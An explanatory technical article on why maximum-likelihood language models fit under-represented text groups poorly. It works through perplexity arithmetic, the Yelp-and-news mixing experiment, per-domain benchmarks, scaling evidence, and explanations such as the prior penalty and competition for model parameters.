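# Why maximum-likelihood language models do worse on under-represented text, and whether worst-case training fixes it

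## How maximum-likelihood training fits a corpus

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a corpus, a large collection that usually mixes many kinds of text, such as news, fiction, product reviews and code. The standard training goal, maximum likelihood, is to choose the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) so that the model gives the whole corpus the highest possible probability. Each kind of text therefore counts toward this goal roughly in proportion to its share of the corpus, so rare kinds count for little. People may then use the model on text with quite different proportions. A restaurant site, for example, might use it only on reviews.

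*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, September 2019) proposed training a single model for the least favourable mixture of topics in its corpus, within limits, instead of the average mixture. Researchers have since used the idea mostly for a related problem, choosing the proportions of different data in the training sets of large models.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

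A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these conditional probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

*N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives a small example of a bigram model, in which each word's probability depends only on the word before it. The data are questions that people asked a restaurant information system in Berkeley. The model gives "I want English food" a probability of about 0.000031, which is the product of 0.25 (a sentence starts with "I"), 0.33 ("want" follows "I"), 0.0011 ("English" follows "want"), 0.5 ("food" follows "English") and 0.68 (the sentence ends after "food").

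Such products shrink towards zero as the text gets longer, so in practice people add logarithms instead. The log loss of a text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, measured in nats. The five factors above contribute 1.39, 1.11, 6.81, 0.69 and 0.39 nats, which add up to 10.39, or 2.08 nats per token. Nearly two thirds of the total comes from the word "English", which hardly ever followed "want" in the Berkeley data. A token with a very small probability raises the average loss far more than a well-predicted token lowers it.

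Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token. Here it is e^2.08, or about 8, so the model did as well on this sentence as if it had spread its probability evenly over eight candidate tokens at every step. Lower is better for both log loss and perplexity.

Perplexity depends on both the model and the text. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the formula with a language whose only words are red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has perplexity 3 on any text. A second model, which gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, has perplexity 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", so it looks better. But on a text made only of blue, the second model's perplexity is 10, while the first model's is still 3.

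Log loss, in nats per token, is the natural logarithm of perplexity. The perplexities of 32 and 43 in the 2019 experiment on restaurant reviews correspond to log losses of 3.47 and 3.76, so the gap of 11 points is 0.30 nats per token. The worse model gives each token about 1.34 times less probability, in the geometric mean, which compounds to a factor of roughly 370 over a sentence of twenty tokens. The same 11 points between perplexities of 100 and 111 would be only 0.10 nats. Differences in perplexity points therefore mean little without the level they start from, while differences in log loss can be compared directly.

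Perplexities are comparable only between models that use the same vocabulary, because splitting text into different tokens creates a different series of prediction problems. A lower perplexity usually goes with better results on practical tasks, as Jurafsky and Martin note, but does not guarantee them.

### What the average log loss measures

The simplest maximum-likelihood estimate of a word's probability is the fraction of the corpus that the word makes up. If "Chinese" occurs 400 times in a corpus of a million words, its estimated probability is 0.0004. This value makes the corpus most probable, but it may be far too high for another corpus where people seldom use the word. Instead of counting words, training a neural language model changes its parameters in small steps to lower the average log loss on the corpus. The goal is the same, because a lower log loss means that the model assigns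 the corpus a higher probability.

A short derivation makes the target precise. Let p be the distribution of text in the corpus and q the distribution that the model defines. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the extra log loss of q compared with p itself, averaged over text drawn from p:

KL(p ‖ q) = average over p of [log p(x) − log q(x)]

Rearranging gives

average log loss of q = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

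where H(p), the entropy of p, is the log loss that remains even for a perfect copy of p, because nobody can fully predict the next word. The parameters of the model do not appear in H(p). So whatever lowers the average log loss lowers the KL divergence by exactly the same amount, and the parameters that minimise one minimise the other. The KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when q equals p. Maximum likelihood therefore aims at a copy of the corpus distribution, with its proportions included.

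Now divide the corpus into groups. A group is a kind of text treated as one unit, and its definition can rest on source, topic or language. Let w(g) be group g's share of the corpus and L(g) the model's average log loss on that group. Then

average log loss = sum over groups of w(g) × L(g)

The derivation above also holds inside each group: L(g) is the entropy of that group's text plus the KL divergence from the group to the model. The entropies again do not depend on the parameters. What training minimises is thus a weighted sum of the groups' own divergences, and the weights are the groups' shares. (An average over tokens uses shares of tokens, and an average over sentences uses shares of sentences.)

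This weighting comes from the definition of an average, so neither better optimisation nor more text in the same proportions will remove it. Developers can change the proportions, though. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training distribution as a weighted sum of domains whose weights are free to choose. One common default is proportional sampling, which weights each domain by how much text it contains. DoReMi (Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead picks the weights with a worst-case objective, and *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) still uses it as a baseline for newer methods.

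### A corpus of 10% reviews and 90% news

The running example from here on is a corpus in which 10% of the sentences are restaurant reviews and 90% are news, a mixture that Oren and colleagues used. If the sentences of both groups are equally long, the training goal is

average log loss = 0.1 × L(reviews) + 0.9 × L(news)

Consider two models with invented but plausible losses, in nats per token, with perplexities in brackets:

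| | News | Reviews | Average over the corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 3.50 (33) | 4.50 (90) | 3.60 (37) |
| Model B | 3.60 (37) | 3.60 (37) | 3.60 (37) |

A and B tie on the maximum-likelihood criterion. If A improved on news by another 0.01 nats, it would score better than B overall, despite being far worse on reviews. Given the shares of news and reviews in the corpus, a gain of 0.01 nats on news offsets a loss of 0.09 nats on reviews. The last column shows no difference between the models, though anyone running a restaurant site would notice one at once.

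Why should a model have to trade one group against the other at all? One reason is that its parameters and its training time are finite, so what goes into fitting news may be missing for reviews. Another is that probabilities must sum to one. Oren and colleagues draw a toy corpus with only six possible sentences, two of them reviews and four of them news, in which reviews again make up 10%. A model that copies this corpus perfectly puts 90% of its probability on news. If the two reviews are equally common, each gets 0.05, whereas a model of reviews alone would give each 0.5. So even a KL divergence of zero from the corpus leaves a tenfold penalty on reviews. (In real sentences the opening words often give the genre away, and the model predicts the rest with that knowledge, so one shouldn't expect a factor of ten on every token.)

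Some text is harder to predict than other text for any model, which is what the entropy term measures, so a higher loss on one group does not by itself show that training has neglected it. Doing badly on reviews therefore has to mean doing badly compared with what a model could achieve on them, for instance one trained only on reviews.

A model's perplexity can differ enormously between groups of text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that reports perplexity separately for 546 English and code domains, some as narrow as a single Reddit forum or programming language. One model had a perplexity of 391,171 on the arXiv papers in one collection and 14 on academic papers in another, or 12.9 nats per token against 2.6. The subject matter overlaps, so the academic genre can hardly explain the gap. Magnusson and colleagues use this case to warn that domains can also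 differ in how the collectors processed the files. A label such as "academic papers" may therefore be too coarse to define a group, because the model has to predict the text as it appears in the file, including its formatting.

It has recently become more important to know which text a perplexity was measured on. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for perplexity as a common measure across AI developers and publishes the company's own measurements. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe these as covering 13 models on one fixed held-out dataset from OpenAI's codebase. A fixed dataset is the right choice for tracking progress over time, but these figures measure fit to one company's code, and a model's loss on restaurant reviews could have changed quite differently.

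### When the test text differs from the corpus

How much the weighting matters depends on the text the model is used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying differences between training and test data, describes both as mixtures of groups whose shares can differ between the two. Comparing these shares gives three cases.

If the test text has the same mixture as the corpus, with one review for every nine news sentences, training minimises the same average loss that matters in use. With enough data, maximum likelihood is then the right tool. The model still does poorly on reviews, but they have a weight of only 10% in the final score.

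The test groups may also all occur in the corpus, but in different proportions. *WILDS* and *Change is Hard* (2023) both define subpopulation shift as this change in proportions. In the extreme case, the test contains only one group, such as reviews. The test sentences can be new, as long as they come from the same distributions as the groups in the corpus. Maximum likelihood can do poorly under this shift however large the corpus is, because it weights each group by its share of the corpus rather than its share of the test. The problem also occurs outside language. In one *WILDS* dataset, a model that classifies land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. For this reason, *WILDS* usually evaluates models under subpopulation shift by their performance on the worst group.

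In the remaining case, the corpus has no text of the kind being tested. Jurafsky and Martin compare n-gram models trained on Shakespeare and on the *Wall Street Journal*, and find that the two generate no sentences in common and rarely share even short phrases. They advise using training text of the right genre and dialect, since tweets in African American English contain words such as "finna" that other varieties do not have. Reweighting the corpus cannot supply a word that isn't in it. However, the boundary of this case is less sharp than its definition suggests. The corpus in the running example has no hotel reviews, but these share a good deal with restaurant reviews (both cover service), and Oren and colleagues also tested their models on hotel reviews.

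Worst-case objectives give a useful guarantee only for subpopulation shift. Training with such an objective minimises the model's highest loss over a fixed set of possible test mixtures. If the actual test mixture is in that set, the model's loss on it cannot exceed that highest loss. The bound also holds when the mixture is unchanged, but it adds nothing useful because maximum likelihood already minimises the loss in that case. There is no bound for kinds of text outside the corpus, so any improvement on them has to be shown by experiment.

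Even under subpopulation shift, the guarantee is only an upper bound on the loss, and that bound may be high if the model fits some group poorly whatever its weight. The guarantee also applies only to groups above a minimum size. Koh and colleagues point out that a test group can be present in training at a very low frequency, somewhere between a rare group and an unseen one. An objective that protects every group with at least a tenth of the corpus covers the reviews in the running example, but gives no guarantee for a group with a hundredth.

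## Measuring how much performance is lost

To measure how much other text harms a group, one can compare the model trained on the mixture with a reference model trained on that group alone. The excess loss is then

excess loss on g = L(g) of the model trained on the mixture − L(g) of the model trained on g alone

with both losses taken on the same held-out text. A positive value means that the other text did harm, and a negative value means that it helped.

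Both models also need the same training text from g. If a researcher kept the mixed model's corpus at a fixed size by replacing some reviews with news, the excess loss would combine the effects of adding news and removing reviews.

### The Yelp and news experiment

Oren and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the same 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews in every training corpus. They then added sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard collection of newswire text, until Yelp made up a chosen share α* of the total, which takes 500,000 × (1 − α*) / α* news sentences. All the test sentences came from Yelp, and none appeared in training.

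| Yelp's share α* | News sentences added | Maximum-likelihood result on Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 | Perplexity 32 |
| 0.7 | about 214,000 | Somewhat better than with Yelp alone |
| 0.4 | 750,000 | Large increases in perplexity begin below this share |
| 0.1 | 4,500,000 | Perplexity 43 |

At a 10% share, the excess loss is the 0.30 nats per token calculated earlier. The model was trained on the same reviews as the Yelp-only model, plus nine times as many other English sentences, but it still predicted reviews worse.

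The improvement around α* = 0.7 shows that the Yelp-only model is not the best possible model of reviews. A moderate amount of news can help because news and reviews share most of their grammar and common words. Excess loss measured against the Yelp-only model therefore slightly understates how far the 10% model is from the best achievable performance.

Two details of the training setup make the comparison harder to interpret. Oren and colleagues chose the learning rate and training length by tuning a model on Yelp alone, which may favour the Yelp-only model. They also report only one training length, 30,000 minibatches of 500 sentences. At α* = 0.1, only about a tenth of those sentences are reviews, so the mixed model makes far fewer passes over the reviews than the Yelp-only model, even though both have the same number of distinct reviews.

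Oren and colleagues checked whether the mixed model had been good at reviews at some point in training and then got worse. They used early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model that did best on a separate set of Yelp sentences. This barely improved on ordinary maximum likelihood, even though it uses knowledge of the test group that a developer might not have.

They also tested the same models on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were in none of the training corpora. Maximum likelihood again did rapidly worse as α* fell from 0.7 to 0.1, so the harm is not limited to text from the same source as the training reviews. But without a reference model trained on hotel reviews, the test shows only how the loss changes with the mixture, not the excess loss.

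### What makes comparisons misleading

The perplexities of 32 and 43 are comparable because both models predict the same tokens of the same text. Many other pairs of perplexities don't meet this condition.

The bigram model from the Berkeley restaurant data had a total log loss of 10.39 nats on "I want English food", or a perplexity of 8 over five tokens. Suppose another model gives the sentence exactly the same probability, but its tokeniser splits "English" in two. The same 10.39 nats now spread over six tokens, and the perplexity drops to 5.7 although nothing about the prediction has improved. A common remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on the tokeniser:

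bits per byte = total log loss in nats / (number of bytes × ln 2)

The sentence has 19 bytes, so both models score 0.79 bits per byte. The correction is slightly inexact because a model may also give some probability to other ways of splitting the same text, which the formula ignores. Magnusson and colleagues cite evidence that the difference is typically below 0.5%, but still recommend using one fixed vocabulary wherever possible.

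Unknown words cause a related problem. Oren and colleagues built one vocabulary from the 10,000 most frequent words of each corpus and replaced every other word, 1–3% of the text, with a single "unknown" token. Predicting that some rare word comes next is much easier than predicting which one. They also replaced names of people and places with category tags. They took both steps for all their models, so the models can be compared fairly with each other, but the perplexity of 32 isn't comparable with perplexities from elsewhere. A vocabulary drawn only from news would have made the problem worse by turning more of the distinctive review words into easy "unknown" tokens.

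Raw perplexities are also a poor guide to which group a model serves worst. *Group then Scale* (2025) reports that BLOOM, a multilingual model, in its small version with 560 million parameters, has a perplexity of 10 for Khmer, 12 for Georgian and 82 for Italian. The model is very unlikely to be eight times better at Khmer than at Italian. The tokeniser probably cuts Khmer and Georgian words into many small pieces, most of which are easy to guess from the pieces before them. Bits per byte would not give a reliable ranking either, because a Khmer or Georgian letter takes three bytes in UTF-8 and most Italian letters take one. One can compare perplexities for the same language before and after a change to the model. Further training lowered the perplexity from 82 to 20 for Italian and from 10 to 3.9 for Khmer.

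Within English, document length can have a similar effect. Magnusson and colleagues found high perplexity on short posts from the social network Gab and lower perplexity on long threads from the message board 4chan, probably because a long thread gives the model more context. As a rough estimate of each domain's inherent difficulty, they take the median perplexity over several models, and they look for models that depart from it.

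A performance gap between two models can arise partly because the test text resembles one model's training data more than the other's. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) compares models trained on native English with models trained on English translated from other languages. With 100 MB of training text, the gap was 1 to 2.5 perplexity points on one set of test domains but 8.84 on FineWeb, a large web corpus. The native-English training text also came from FineWeb, so part of the larger gap may reflect the source of the text rather than the translation.

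An average can hide a model's failure on one group, and how much it hides depends on how the average is taken. Suppose a model is tested on seven equally large domains and has a perplexity of 391,171 on one of them (the arXiv figure from Paloma) and 14 on each of the other six. Pooling all the tokens gives a perplexity of about 60, which looks mediocre but plausible. Averaging the seven perplexities gives nearly 56,000, which hides the model's good performance on the other six domains. Reporting each domain separately avoids both problems.

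Even a sound measurement of log loss may not predict how useful a model is. Magnusson and colleagues ranked six models by perplexity on various sources and by accuracy on various tasks. The two rankings agreed for some pairs of source and task and were nearly reversed for others. These correlations are fragile with only six models, as they point out.

### Many domains at once

Paloma covers hundreds of groups and uses larger models than the Yelp experiment, which covers two groups and uses models that are small by current standards. Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each, varying only the corpus. Three of the corpora (C4, mC4-en and Falcon RefinedWeb) consist only of filtered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The other three (The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma) add curated sources such as books, academic papers and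 code.

The three Common Crawl models produced the extreme gaps. The C4 model had the perplexity of 391,171 on arXiv papers. The Falcon RefinedWeb model reached 21,652 and the mC4-en model 1,409 on code in Max, a programming language for music. These domains contain a lot of LaTeX and other code, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that the web filters had removed such text completely. If so, the text was missing from the training data rather than rare, and reweighting cannot fix that. The gaps between domains were much steadier during training for the models trained on mixed sources.

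More training did not always help the domains that were behind. Between about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains and the mC4-en model on 43. The other four models improved on nearly every domain, but at unequal rates. Across all six models, the most improved domain typically gained 1.57 times as fast as the least improved one, measured by the fall in the logarithm of log loss for each tenfold increase in tokens. A domain may improve slowly because the model already fits it about as well as it can. This may be true of mathematics exercises, which improved slowly but started from a low perplexity.

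Later studies have used parts of the benchmark. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), for example, reports bits per byte on seven of the benchmark's sources.

Paloma does not measure excess loss as the Yelp experiment does, because it has no models trained on each domain alone. Such baselines can be hard to get for large models. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) reports models of up to at least 760 million parameters trained on a small amount of text in a target language, with and without English. The larger models diverged when trained on the target language alone. Their loss can't serve as a baseline because it doesn't show how well the language can be predicted.

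### Whether gaps shrink with scale

A special training objective would be unnecessary if larger models closed the gaps between groups on their own. One way to check whether they do is to measure how a model's loss on one kind of text changes as its loss on another falls.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, ranging from web text to pure code, and measured their losses on the other datasets too. The two losses of a model follow a curve of the form

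L(other) ≈ K × (L(own) − E(own))^κ + E(transfer)

Here E(own) is the loss the model would still have on its own dataset with unlimited parameters and data, E(transfer) is the loss that same ideal model would have on the other text, and K and κ are fitted numbers. As a model grows, the term with K shrinks to zero and E(transfer) remains. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that, even for two mixtures as similar as SlimPajama and the SmolLM corpus, E(transfer) can be well above the loss reached by training directly on the other text, in which case some excess loss remains at any scale.

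For models trained on web text with little code and tested on code, the curve also flattens (κ is above 1). If κ were 2, for example, the first half of the remaining fall in web loss would bring three quarters of the remaining gain on code. The floors are extrapolations, since the largest models in the study had 3.3 billion parameters, but it is clear enough that getting better at English prose eventually stops helping much with code.

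*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are versions of models saved during training, and changed one ingredient at a time. Changing the training data substantially shifted the curve relating one loss to another. Changing the tokeniser or architecture had a minor effect, and changing the model's size, context length or optimiser had little or none. Making a model larger therefore mostly moves it further along the curve set by its training data. The paper measured test loss on correct answers to benchmark questions, so applying the result to a rare kind of running text is an extrapolation. The gap between the two losses can also shrink or grow along a single curve, so it needs to be measured directly.

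Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, did this with 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for training. They divide a group's loss by the loss of a baseline group and fit the ratio as

relative loss = γ × C^Δ

where C is the training compute. The constant γ takes up the initial disparity, including any difference in inherent difficulty. A negative Δ means that the gap narrows with compute, and a positive one that it widens.

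Gaps in loss between academic subjects narrowed on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows how much higher the loss was in other subjects than in science and technology (STEM) subjects.

| Training corpus | Subject | At 10¹⁸ operations | At 10²⁰ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonPile (openly licensed text) | Humanities | 29% | within 5% |
| | Social sciences | 16% | within 5% |
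| | Miscellaneous | 19% | within 5% |
| DCLM (filtered web text) | Humanities | 21% | 12% |
| | Social sciences | 8% | 2% |
| | Miscellaneous | 4% | about 0% |

This is good evidence that scale alone can remove some gaps, at a rate that depends on the corpus. The largest of these training runs used far less compute than any current flagship model, so a 12% gap may well be smaller in practice.

The evidence on languages is less encouraging. *BenchMAX* (2025) compares models of different sizes within the same family. In most families, the larger model had the smaller gap between English and other languages only slightly more than half the time. Gemma2 with 9 billion parameters had smaller gaps on most tasks than the version with 27 billion. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) keeps the content constant by posing the same questions in English and in their original language. Individual models answered between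 9.3% and 57.5% of the region-specific questions correctly in English but incorrectly in the original language. On questions not tied to a region, larger open-weight models were more accurate overall, but *INCLUDE-2.0* found no reliable evidence that their gap was smaller. Both benchmarks measure accuracy, so they could have missed a narrowing of the gap in log loss.

Dialects of English fall in between. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Gopher models, compares perplexity on tweets in African American-aligned and White-aligned English. Perplexity was higher on the African American-aligned tweets at every model size, and the gap did not close because perplexity fell at roughly the same rate for both. Held and colleagues later found more varied results for written English from different countries. With more compute, performance on some regions' English caught up with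 performance on US English, while for others the gap widened or stayed the same. Models improved faster on English from regions with more English-speaking internet users, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 on all three corpora. This is what one would expect if rare varieties benefit less from scale, although the number of internet users is only a rough proxy for how much of each variety the corpora contain.

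Held and colleagues also tested the effects of model size and the amount of training text separately, since the two usually grow together. With the training text fixed at 10 billion tokens, increasing model size changed the regions' relative losses much as extra compute had. With model size fixed, adding tokens lowered the loss for every region but left the regions' losses relative to US English almost unchanged.

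## Finding the cause of the loss

Oren and colleagues hypothesise that the loss on reviews arises because maximum likelihood optimises for common sentences at the expense of rare ones. Their experiment cannot settle this, because adding news changes several things at once. Reviews become less probable before the model has read any of the text, they get a smaller share of the training steps, and they have to share the model's parameters with more news. Each of these changes can raise the loss on reviews. Longer training makes up for a shortage of steps, and a larger model for a shortage of parameters, but neither helps if the cause is that reviews are improbable to begin with.

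### What a perfect copy of the mixture loses

Suppose a model has all the parameters and training it could need, and copies the mixture exactly. Write p(x | g) for the probability of text x among the texts of group g, and w for the group's share. The model then gives x the probability

q(x) = w × p(x | g) + (1 − w) × p(x | other groups)

The part from the other groups cannot be negative, so q(x) is at least w × p(x | g). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

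−log q(x) ≤ −log p(x | g) + log(1/w)

Here −log p(x | g) is the loss of a perfect model of the group alone. The loss of a perfect model of the mixture is therefore at most log(1/w) nats higher on each text. We can call this maximum increase the prior penalty. At w = 0.1 it is 2.30 nats, a factor of ten in probability, as in the toy corpus of six sentences.

By Bayes' rule, the exact excess on a text is log(P(g | x) / w), where P(g | x) is the probability that a text with these words belongs to group g. A sentence that could only be a review has the full excess of 2.30 nats. The excess is log(0.5 / 0.1), or 1.61 nats, for a sentence that is equally likely to be a review or news, and it may be zero for a review that reads exactly like news. This is consistent with three reviews in Oren and colleagues' error analysis that maximum likelihood predicted better than their worst-case method did.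 Those reviews are about an accident, an address and the location of a business, all of which could come up in news.

The penalty applies once per text, however long the text is, so how much it adds per token depends on length. As an illustration, assume that the Yelp sentences average 12 tokens and that the model treats each sentence as a separate text. Then 2.30 nats per sentence is 0.19 nats per token, which would take a perplexity of 32 to about 39. The measured figure was 43. On these assumptions the prior penalty covers at most two thirds of the excess loss, and it could cover all of it only if the sentences averaged fewer than eight tokens. (The calculation also treats the Yelp-only model as a perfect model of reviews, which it isn't.)

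The penalty hardly matters for long documents. Over 1,000 tokens, 2.30 nats would raise perplexity only from 32 to 32.07. Even a kind of text that makes up a millionth of the corpus has a penalty of only 13.8 nats per document, or 0.014 per token at that length. Magnusson and colleagues measured a gap of more than 10 nats per token between two collections of academic papers, which must have another cause. For text that is missing from the corpus, w is zero and the bound is infinite, so it puts no limit on the loss.

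### How often the model reads each review

Real models also have a limited number of training steps. The Yelp experiment used 30,000 minibatches of 500 sentences, which is 15 million sentences counting repeats. If every mixture had this budget, each review was used about 30 times when the corpus was all Yelp and about 3 times when Yelp made up a tenth of it.

| Yelp's share | Sentences in the corpus | Presentations of each review | Largest possible prior penalty per review |
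| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 500,000 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.7 | about 714,000 | 21 | 0.36 nats |
| 0.4 | 1,250,000 | 12 | 0.92 nats |
| 0.1 | 5,000,000 | 3 | 2.30 nats |

Oren and colleagues equate the 30,000 minibatches with 100 passes over the Yelp data. That does not match their other figures, since 100 passes over 500,000 sentences would mean showing the model 50 million sentences, counting repeats. If 100 is right, each review came up 10 times when Yelp made up 10% of the training data. Either way, the mixed model was trained on each review a tenth as often as the Yelp-only model was.

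The same effect appears in a single training step. Each step moves the parameters slightly against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Like the average loss, the gradient weights each group by its share, so with w = 0.1 the reviews' contribution is scaled down to a tenth. Oren and colleagues used accelerated gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, so nothing in the procedure compensated for this smaller weight.

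The obvious test is to train the 10% model ten times as long, so that it reads each review as often as the Yelp-only model does. If the excess loss disappeared, the cause would be too few training steps. Oren and colleagues do not report such a run, and their early-stopping experiment cannot replace it because it can show only whether a model trained for too long, not whether it stopped too soon.

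Experiments with invented facts suggest how much repetition matters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of fictional people with randomly chosen attributes, such as birth date, birth city and university. Because the attributes were random, they could calculate how many bits of information about them a trained model must contain. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in varying words, compared with about 1 bit after 100 exposures. Repetition can therefore keep helping models learn arbitrary facts well beyond the 30 presentations in the Yelp experiment, although much of what a model needs for reviews is grammar and vocabulary that also appear in news.

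How well a model learns a rare word doesn't depend only on how often the word appears in training. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark for rare words, compared models of the same size trained on 10 million and on 100 million words. When words occurred equally often in both corpora, the models trained on the larger one learned them better on average, even though the words made up only a tenth as much of it. *LongTail-Swap* attributes this to a better grasp of context. The rest of the training text can evidently help a model learn a rare word more than it interferes, as a moderate amount of news did for reviews.

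### Competition for the model's parameters

Testing whether other text does harm beyond taking up training steps requires holding the number of exposures to each fact constant. Allen-Zhu and Li drew only an eighth of the training tokens from useful biographies and the rest from other biographies that served as "junk". They trained eight times as long, so each useful fact still had 100 exposures. The table compares the useful knowledge stored after this training with the amount stored by a model that had 100 exposures and no junk.

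| Junk in the other seven eighths | Exposures of the useful facts | Useful knowledge stored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million people | 100 | 20 times less |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times less |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times less |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times less |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | no change |
| 100 million people, with a special token before each useful text | 100 | 2 times less |
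| 100 million people, with a special token before each useful text | 300 | no change |

The twentyfold drop cannot come from fewer presentations, because the number of presentations was the same. Nor did the junk simply fill the model's memory. In two of the settings, the average junk biography appeared only 0.2 or 0.05 times in all of training, and Allen-Zhu and Li judge that the model learned almost nothing from it. The junk mostly slowed learning, since longer training undid a large part of the damage, though not all of it. A model without junk stores about twice as much after 1,000 exposures as after 100, so at an equal 1,000 exposures the model trained with junk still stored less by a factor of about two and a half.

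The repetitive junk also helps identify the cause, because it did no harm. A model soon learns a thousand biographies, and text it already predicts well produces only small gradients. The effect of the other text therefore depends on how much the model still has to learn from it, as well as on how much of it there is. By this reasoning, varied news should compete with reviews more than the same number of near-identical sentences would.

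Longer training does not always help. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web corpus, and tested whether models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". A 70-million-parameter model completed almost none correctly when biographies made up 25% of the tokens or less, and it began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, which had four times as many people to learn, had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% of the tokens and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

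Gu and colleagues then tested whether the smaller model just needed more training. At a 20% share, they extended training from 32 billion to 512 billion tokens, which exposed the model to each biography about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. They also measured how many steps the model needed to reach a given accuracy. If accuracy depended only on the number of exposures, halving the share would double the steps. The results fit this pattern for shares above 40%. Below that, the number of steps grew much faster, and they estimated the growth to be at least exponential in 1/w.

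The model did not lack room for the facts. There were 320,000 biographies, and Allen-Zhu and Li put the content of a similar biography at about 48 bits, which makes some 15 million bits in all. At 2 bits per parameter, 70 million parameters could hold about nine times as much. Gu and colleagues explain the failure with a model of how training would divide a limited capacity if it minimised the average loss perfectly. Suppose each fact comes up with probability p within the biographies. Storing one more bit about such a fact lowers the average loss by w × p. Using that bit for web text instead lowers the average loss by (1 − w) × s(M), where s(M) is the gain on web text from one more bit when the model's capacity is M. The facts are worth storing only if

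w × p > (1 − w) × s(M)

A small model can still improve a lot on web text, so s(M) is large and the model stores none of the biographies. As the model grows, s(M) falls. All the biographies have the same p, so they all become worth storing at the same model size, and accuracy jumps.

If the loss on web text falls with capacity as M^(−b), then s(M) falls as M^(−b−1), and the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should be proportional to 1/M^(b+1). Gu and colleagues estimated b at 0.283 from the web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. When they measured the threshold directly, they found an exponent of 1.152, which means a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. They found a similar pattern in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, where larger models could answer questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects. These results support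 the general trend better than any particular exponent, because the slope differed between families and the study used page views to approximate each fact's frequency.

Removing data can therefore help. Gu and colleagues trained on random subsets of the 1.28 million biographies, keeping the biographies' total share of the corpus fixed. When they kept half of the biographies, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on the full set rose from near zero to 37%. Keeping 56% gave 40%, and keeping 62.5% brought accuracy back to near zero. For arbitrary facts, a group's share of the corpus is a poor guide to what the model will learn about it, because the same share may contain a few facts repeated often or many facts repeated rarely.

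It is unclear how much of this applies to restaurant reviews. The theory assumes that the biographies and the web text share no information, whereas news and reviews overlap a good deal. Gu and colleagues also expect less abrupt transitions in real datasets, whose contents vary in difficulty. Competition for parameters is most plausible for the parts of reviews that news does not share, such as dish names. Repeating the Yelp experiment with models of several sizes would show how much this competition affects performance on reviews.

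#### Why larger models retain rare material

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an account that connects the number of updates with model size. They start from a simple network that learns several regression tasks at once and has room for only N features, which are the internal quantities it computes from its input. They prove that the best such network keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

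utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task

Suppose a common task has a frequency of 0.9 and a rare one 0.1, and the importance of successive features within each task falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16. Multiplying frequency by importance gives the common task's features utilities of 0.9, 0.225, 0.1 and 0.056, while the rare task's start at 0.1 and 0.025. A network with room for two features represents only features of the common task. With room for four, it represents three from the common task and one from the rare task, because the rare task's most important feature has the same utility as the common task's third.

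Training reaches this allocation because updates from common and rare tasks compete. In a small network, an example of the rare task shifts the parameters towards a useful feature, but updates from common tasks undo the shift before the next rare example comes. A larger network can learn all the features the common tasks require, so the gradients from those tasks become weak and the rare feature survives. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for many steps and then presenting the missed examples all at once. Longer gaps did more damage, especially to narrow networks, even though the total number of examples stayed the same.

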